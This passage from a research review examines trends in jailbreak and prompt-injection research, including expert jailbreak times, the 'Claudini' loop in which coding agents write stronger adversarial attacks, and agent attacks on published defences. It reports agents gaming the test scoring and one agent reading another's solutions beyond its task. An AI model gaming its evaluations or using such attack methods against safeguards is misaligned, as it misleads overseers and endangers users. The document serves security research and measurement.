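The main analysis also covers only 103,981 conversations, fewer than the headline figure, and the trend over time comes only from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations published in 2024. The study is good evidence that ordinary users who sent toxic messages didn't make them more elaborate over the period WildChat covers.

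### Skilled attackers and the time they need

Public records are also likely to miss skilled attackers. Someone who has found a valuable jailbreak has little reason to use it in a chat service that publishes its logs, and a few such people would hardly change the average of a hundred thousand conversations. In the late-2025 competition, a few skilled contestants disproportionately influenced the results. Creo and colleagues accept that researchers and other advanced attackers might exceed the limit they describe.

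The time experts need to jailbreak a model is a better measure of how skilled attacks are changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same result as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed for a universal jailbreak, one that works on requests in general. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, puts the times at 10 minutes and 7 hours, a factor of 42.

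The increase doesn't hold for every model or request. Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Jailbreaking the latest models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. He attributes the gains to companies' investment in protecting against selected kinds of misuse, and finds that a model's general capability explains less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute's testers eventually found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

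*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

The increase in hours of human work shows that some defences have improved, and suggests that attacks on the best-protected models now require more persistence or skill. It doesn't show that attackers have started using knowledge of models' internals, because an expert can spend seven hours on trial and error. Hours of human work may also soon become a poor measure of security, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

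## AI agents that write attack algorithms

Most automated attacks search for text that works against a model. Since early 2026, researchers have also used AI agents to improve the search. An agent writes a new attack algorithm, tests it and uses the result to write the next one. Agents have produced attacks stronger than the published ones they started from, mostly by combining and tuning known parts.

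### The Claudini loop

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of 33 attack methods from 2019 to 2026, with their scores. The library includes GCG and many related methods. In each round, the agent reads what it needs from the library and from a log of its earlier attempts, writes a new algorithm and runs it through a fixed test. It then logs the main idea and what to try next. The team calls this process autoresearch, after a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026.

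Every algorithm gets the same computing budget, counted in arithmetic operations, so that methods that use gradients can be compared with methods that don't. Running a model with N parameters on n tokens takes about 2Nn operations, and computing a gradient takes another 4Nn. A run with a gradient therefore uses three times as much of the budget as a run without one.

In one of the main experiments, the algorithms had to make Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, produce randomly chosen tokens. The score was the average loss per token, where a loss of 2.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for each target token, and a loss of 0.12 to about 89%. Random targets have nothing to do with harmful requests, so they test only how good the search is. For the same reason, the team removed or replaced jailbreak-specific parts, such as terms that suppress refusals, in most of the nine methods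 that had them.

### Stronger attacks, but not on every model

The team tested the agent-written algorithms on two models meant to resist attack. One was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks content against a safety policy. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 32 (80%) and the best earlier method on 19 (47.5%). With so few requests, the true gap could be from about 13 to 52 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

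Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained to ignore instructions in outside material. The best agent-written algorithms got a prompt injection past it in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. This is the more surprising result because the agents had developed these algorithms on other models, with random targets. However, the attacks might work less often in practice. They fed tokens directly to the model, and some of the resulting strings would split into different tokens if an attacker pasted them into a document.

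In the first version of their paper, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agents' algorithms against at most 10% for earlier methods on the safeguard model, and 100% against 56% in prompt injection. The latest version doesn't explain why the results changed. It describes two agent runs against the safeguard model and still gives 40% for the best algorithm from the first, so the 80% probably comes from the second. But a second run can't explain why the earlier methods also did much better, so the team must have changed the test or improved how it ran those methods. In prompt injection, the agents' lead shrank from 44 percentage points in the first version to 18 in the latest.

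The agents' algorithms were ahead on the random-target scores. The table gives the loss on new targets for plain GCG, the earlier method with the best average (a version of I-GCG tuned by a standard program called Optuna), and one of the two agent-written algorithms that tied for the lowest average. A lower loss is better.

| Model attacked | GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Agent-written algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
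| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent's algorithm did worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B, which many published GCG results use. Most of its lead over tuned I-GCG comes from Llama-3-8B and from Qwen-2.5-7B, the model it was written to attack.

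Tuning old methods produced about half the improvement that the agents achieved. The best earlier method averaged 3.23 without tuning. Tuning lowered the average by 0.72, and the agents lowered it by a further 0.66. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of the old ones. A comparison with old methods at their default settings can make an attack look more novel than it is.

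### Where the improvements came from

The team also traced how each algorithm descended from earlier ones. This record is more informative than the success rates because it shows how the agents achieved them. The table sorts the versions from two Claude runs, using the paper's lists of the main designs and counts of their tuned variants.

| | Safeguard model, first run | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
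| All versions | 189 | 124 |
| Designs listed | 12 | 14 |
| Versions that only tune a listed design | 34 | 87 |
| Versions that exploit the test | 92 | none listed |
| Other versions | 51 | 23 |

In the random-target run, the loss fell from 5.24 to 4.15 while Claude tried combinations based on GCG. It fell to 0.54 after Claude merged a continuous-relaxation method with a published trick for rescaling gradients inside the network, then tuned the result. It reached 0.12 after another merger and 46 tuned variants. The paper gives each design's best score after tuning, so we can't completely separate the gains from merging and from tuning.

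New ideas were rare, and Panfilov and colleagues found them mainly in steps that help a stuck search escape. In the random-target run, Claude added such steps after it had reached 0.12, and the best of these versions scored only 0.37. However, the best algorithm from the second safeguard run included a similar step. This idea was new only to attacks of this kind, since it is a form of iterated local search, which a handbook of optimisation methods described in 2003.

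Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, worked separately from Claude and merged the same two methods, with different settings. The two agents may have found the same promising combination simply because they read the same library.

In the first safeguard run, Claude exploited the test from about version 95 onward, so almost half the versions were not improvements. For example, it searched for lucky random starting points and started runs from the results of earlier ones. The recorded loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but results on held-out targets did not improve. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts that lowered the score without improving the search. An agent in a third run noticed that Claude was working on the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. The search was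 automated, but people still had to check whether a better score meant a better attack.

The agents also depended heavily on the library. When one agent had only GCG to start from, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, which is worse than the 1.70 achieved by only tuning the best earlier method. Even then, the agent's underlying model had probably been trained on many of the attack papers.

Panfilov and colleagues "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty", but they think their setup may be the reason. Their agents could learn only from complete runs of an attack, whereas a human researcher would try half-formed ideas, look at how an attack fails and develop a feel for the model. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by letting an agent work the way a human researcher would.

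*AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that improves programs for attacking models through their public interfaces, without access to the weights. When the agent could rewrite the whole program, its success rate was 33.4 percentage points higher than when it could only adjust parameters, and 14.9 points higher than when it could only add templates. So an agent's results can depend a great deal on what its designers allow it to change.

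### Systematic, but not guided by mechanism

*Claudini* comes closer to systematic attack research than other work on the GCG family. A program does the searching, all methods have the same budget, and a record of which method each new one was derived from links most improvements to a particular change. *Claudini* also fits the exception Nasr and colleagues make for simple search problems.

The equal conditions put SlotGCG at a disadvantage, because it relies on choosing where to insert tokens and the test allowed them only at the end. SlotGCG did very well in its own paper, but its average loss here was worse than plain GCG's (11.2 compared with 4.4). Panfilov and colleagues warn that a low rank in their test doesn't make a method weak.

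The attacks are not guided by mechanism, because the agents didn't start from a tested claim about what happens inside a model. Knowing how models refuse wouldn't have helped, since the targets were random. Claude once added a published term based on the model's internal activations. The best loss with that term was 1.51, compared with 0.54 for the same design without it, but Claude spent more effort tuning the simpler version.

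Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a loop that demands an explanation before each attack. One AI agent states why an attack should work, what condition it depends on and what evidence would refute the explanation. Another agent then writes the attack, and a third compares the target's behaviour with the explanation. The system keeps an explanation if it has at least three confirmations, if at least one of the confirming attacks succeeded, and if

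(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation give a high enough score, 4/6 (0.67), but a second refutation lowers it to 4/7 (0.57), which is too low.

The targets were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each tested with three Chinese models. The loop found 117 explanations. One was that a series of edits can remove a security check even though each edit looks harmless. With one attempt at each new task, attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method.

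The 14-point lead probably overstates the value of the explanations. The rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to discover attacks, whereas the loop used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Mao and colleagues also ran the attacks that came with the three benchmarks, and those attacks averaged 37.0%. The loop beat them by only ten points on average and did slightly worse than them on one benchmark.

These attacks still partly meet the test for mechanism guidance, because the explanation comes before the attack and can be proved wrong. Mao and colleagues also blocked the conditions that the explanations named, which cut the success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, about 14 more than the best general defence did. But the loop had no access to the models' internals, and its explanations concern an agent's behaviour, such as whether it checks a claim of ownership before changing a file. They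 are therefore more like the two hypotheses about safety training than like the refusal direction.

### Agents against published defences

Improving a score in a clean test is easier than breaking a defence in somebody else's code. The 2025 preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* measured the difference using 75 implementations of published defences for image classifiers. Fifty-one were research code, written by the defences' inventors or other researchers. The other 24 came from a course whose instructors had rewritten defences to make them easy to study. An agent was counted as breaking a defence if its adversarial images reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half the normal level.

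The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has higher scores because it includes a newer model and a combination of several agents.

| Agent | Version | Exercise-like code | Real research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ICML | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | ICML | 87% | 37% |

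The 13% is approximate because the preprint gives two counts of the real defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke, six of 51 in one place and nine in another. This discrepancy doesn't matter here, because the gap between the two kinds of code is much larger.

The preprint also recorded where the agents got stuck across four required stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the defended classifier running in a standard form for 31 of the real defences, made it possible to compute gradients through 22, completed a one-step attack on 13 and extended that attack to many steps on 11. Old software caused many failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

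When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but never worked out how to correct it. Athalye and colleagues had worked this out in 2018, and their attacks depended on it. Giving an agent the paper that had broken a defence didn't significantly improve its success rate either. So the agents of early 2025 could apply standard attacks but couldn't do the reasoning an adaptive attack needs.

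These scores are for 2025 models, and agents have become much better at programming since then. More recent studies have focused on defences against prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten of them with automated attacks that adapt to the defence. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five of the defences cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to nearly zero, but the adaptive attacks got through four of those five. Some defences resisted the adaptive attacks, especially those that protect the system around the model.

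In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on *Claudini*, used the Claudini loop to attack their own defence. The defence limits how much each attention head attends to untrusted text. For each head, it learns a number g, multiplies the head's attention to that text by 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and rescales all the attention weights so that they again add up to 1. It can thus keep heads that follow instructions from attending to a web page while other heads still attend to it.

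GPT-5.6 Sol spent 50 rounds adapting the best Claudini attack to this defence. The adapted attack still succeeded against half the test cases, but needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or an older defence. Since the agent had adapted the attack only to the new defence, attacks adapted to the other two targets might have broken them even sooner. Even so, a factor of three won't stop an attacker with more computing time. The defenders used knowledge of a model's internals, basing their design on research into how attention heads respond to injected instructions, while the agent mainly tried to reduce a loss.

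### What cheap variants do to the counts

The two runs in the table above produced 313 versions of attack algorithms. The list of adversarial-example papers gains fewer papers than that in a typical month. All 313 versions went into one paper, and the study also has a single entry, the *Claudini* page, in a catalogue of attack research kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes security tests for AI applications.

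The agents used ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, plus five graphics processors. With GPT-5.5, an experiment took about 19 minutes, so a run of 100 took about 32 hours. There are 528 ways to combine 33 methods in pairs and 5,456 ways to combine them in threes. Many attacks in GCG's family added only one term or changed one step, yet were named and published in their own papers. By that standard, other researchers could use an agent to produce enough variants for dozens of papers without a new idea about why attacks work.

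The number of papers doesn't show this effect yet. August 2026, five months after *Claudini* appeared, had about as many papers as the previous autumn. AI-assisted writing could also raise the number, and the two effects would be hard to tell apart.

Variants that are easy to produce might even reduce the number of papers. *AutoAdvExBench* points out that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, and that published attacks tend to break eight to thirteen at once. If anyone can produce a merged and tuned attack in two days, reviewers may stop regarding those attacks as contributions too. The number of working attacks would then grow faster than the number of papers about them. But preprints don't have to get past reviewers, so a count based on preprints could still rise.

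Other tools turn published attacks into software. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses agents to plan, write and check a working program for each attack paper, with a common interface for testing. *Paper2Skill* (2026) converts papers into reusable components and compares the success rates of six reproduced methods with the published rates. Such tools could reduce the errors that arise when every team writes its own version of an attack, but they also make it easier to generate more attacks. *RedDarwin* (2026) starts with a set of published jailbreaks written as programs, changes and recombines them, and adds the successful results to the set.

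Catalogues of techniques should be less affected, because their editors group similar attacks. A faster search for adversarial text would probably not add an entry to ATLAS. Mao and colleagues sorted their 117 explanations into eight families, so the same experiment could add either eight or 117 entries to a catalogue. A list that relied on names would also count one algorithm twice, because Claude and Kimi arrived at it by separate routes.

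A stricter count, based on Panfilov and colleagues' advice on comparisons, would include a new method only if, on the same budget, it beat tuned versions of existing methods and simple combinations of them. Most of the 313 versions would fail that test, including the 92 that only exploited the scoring.
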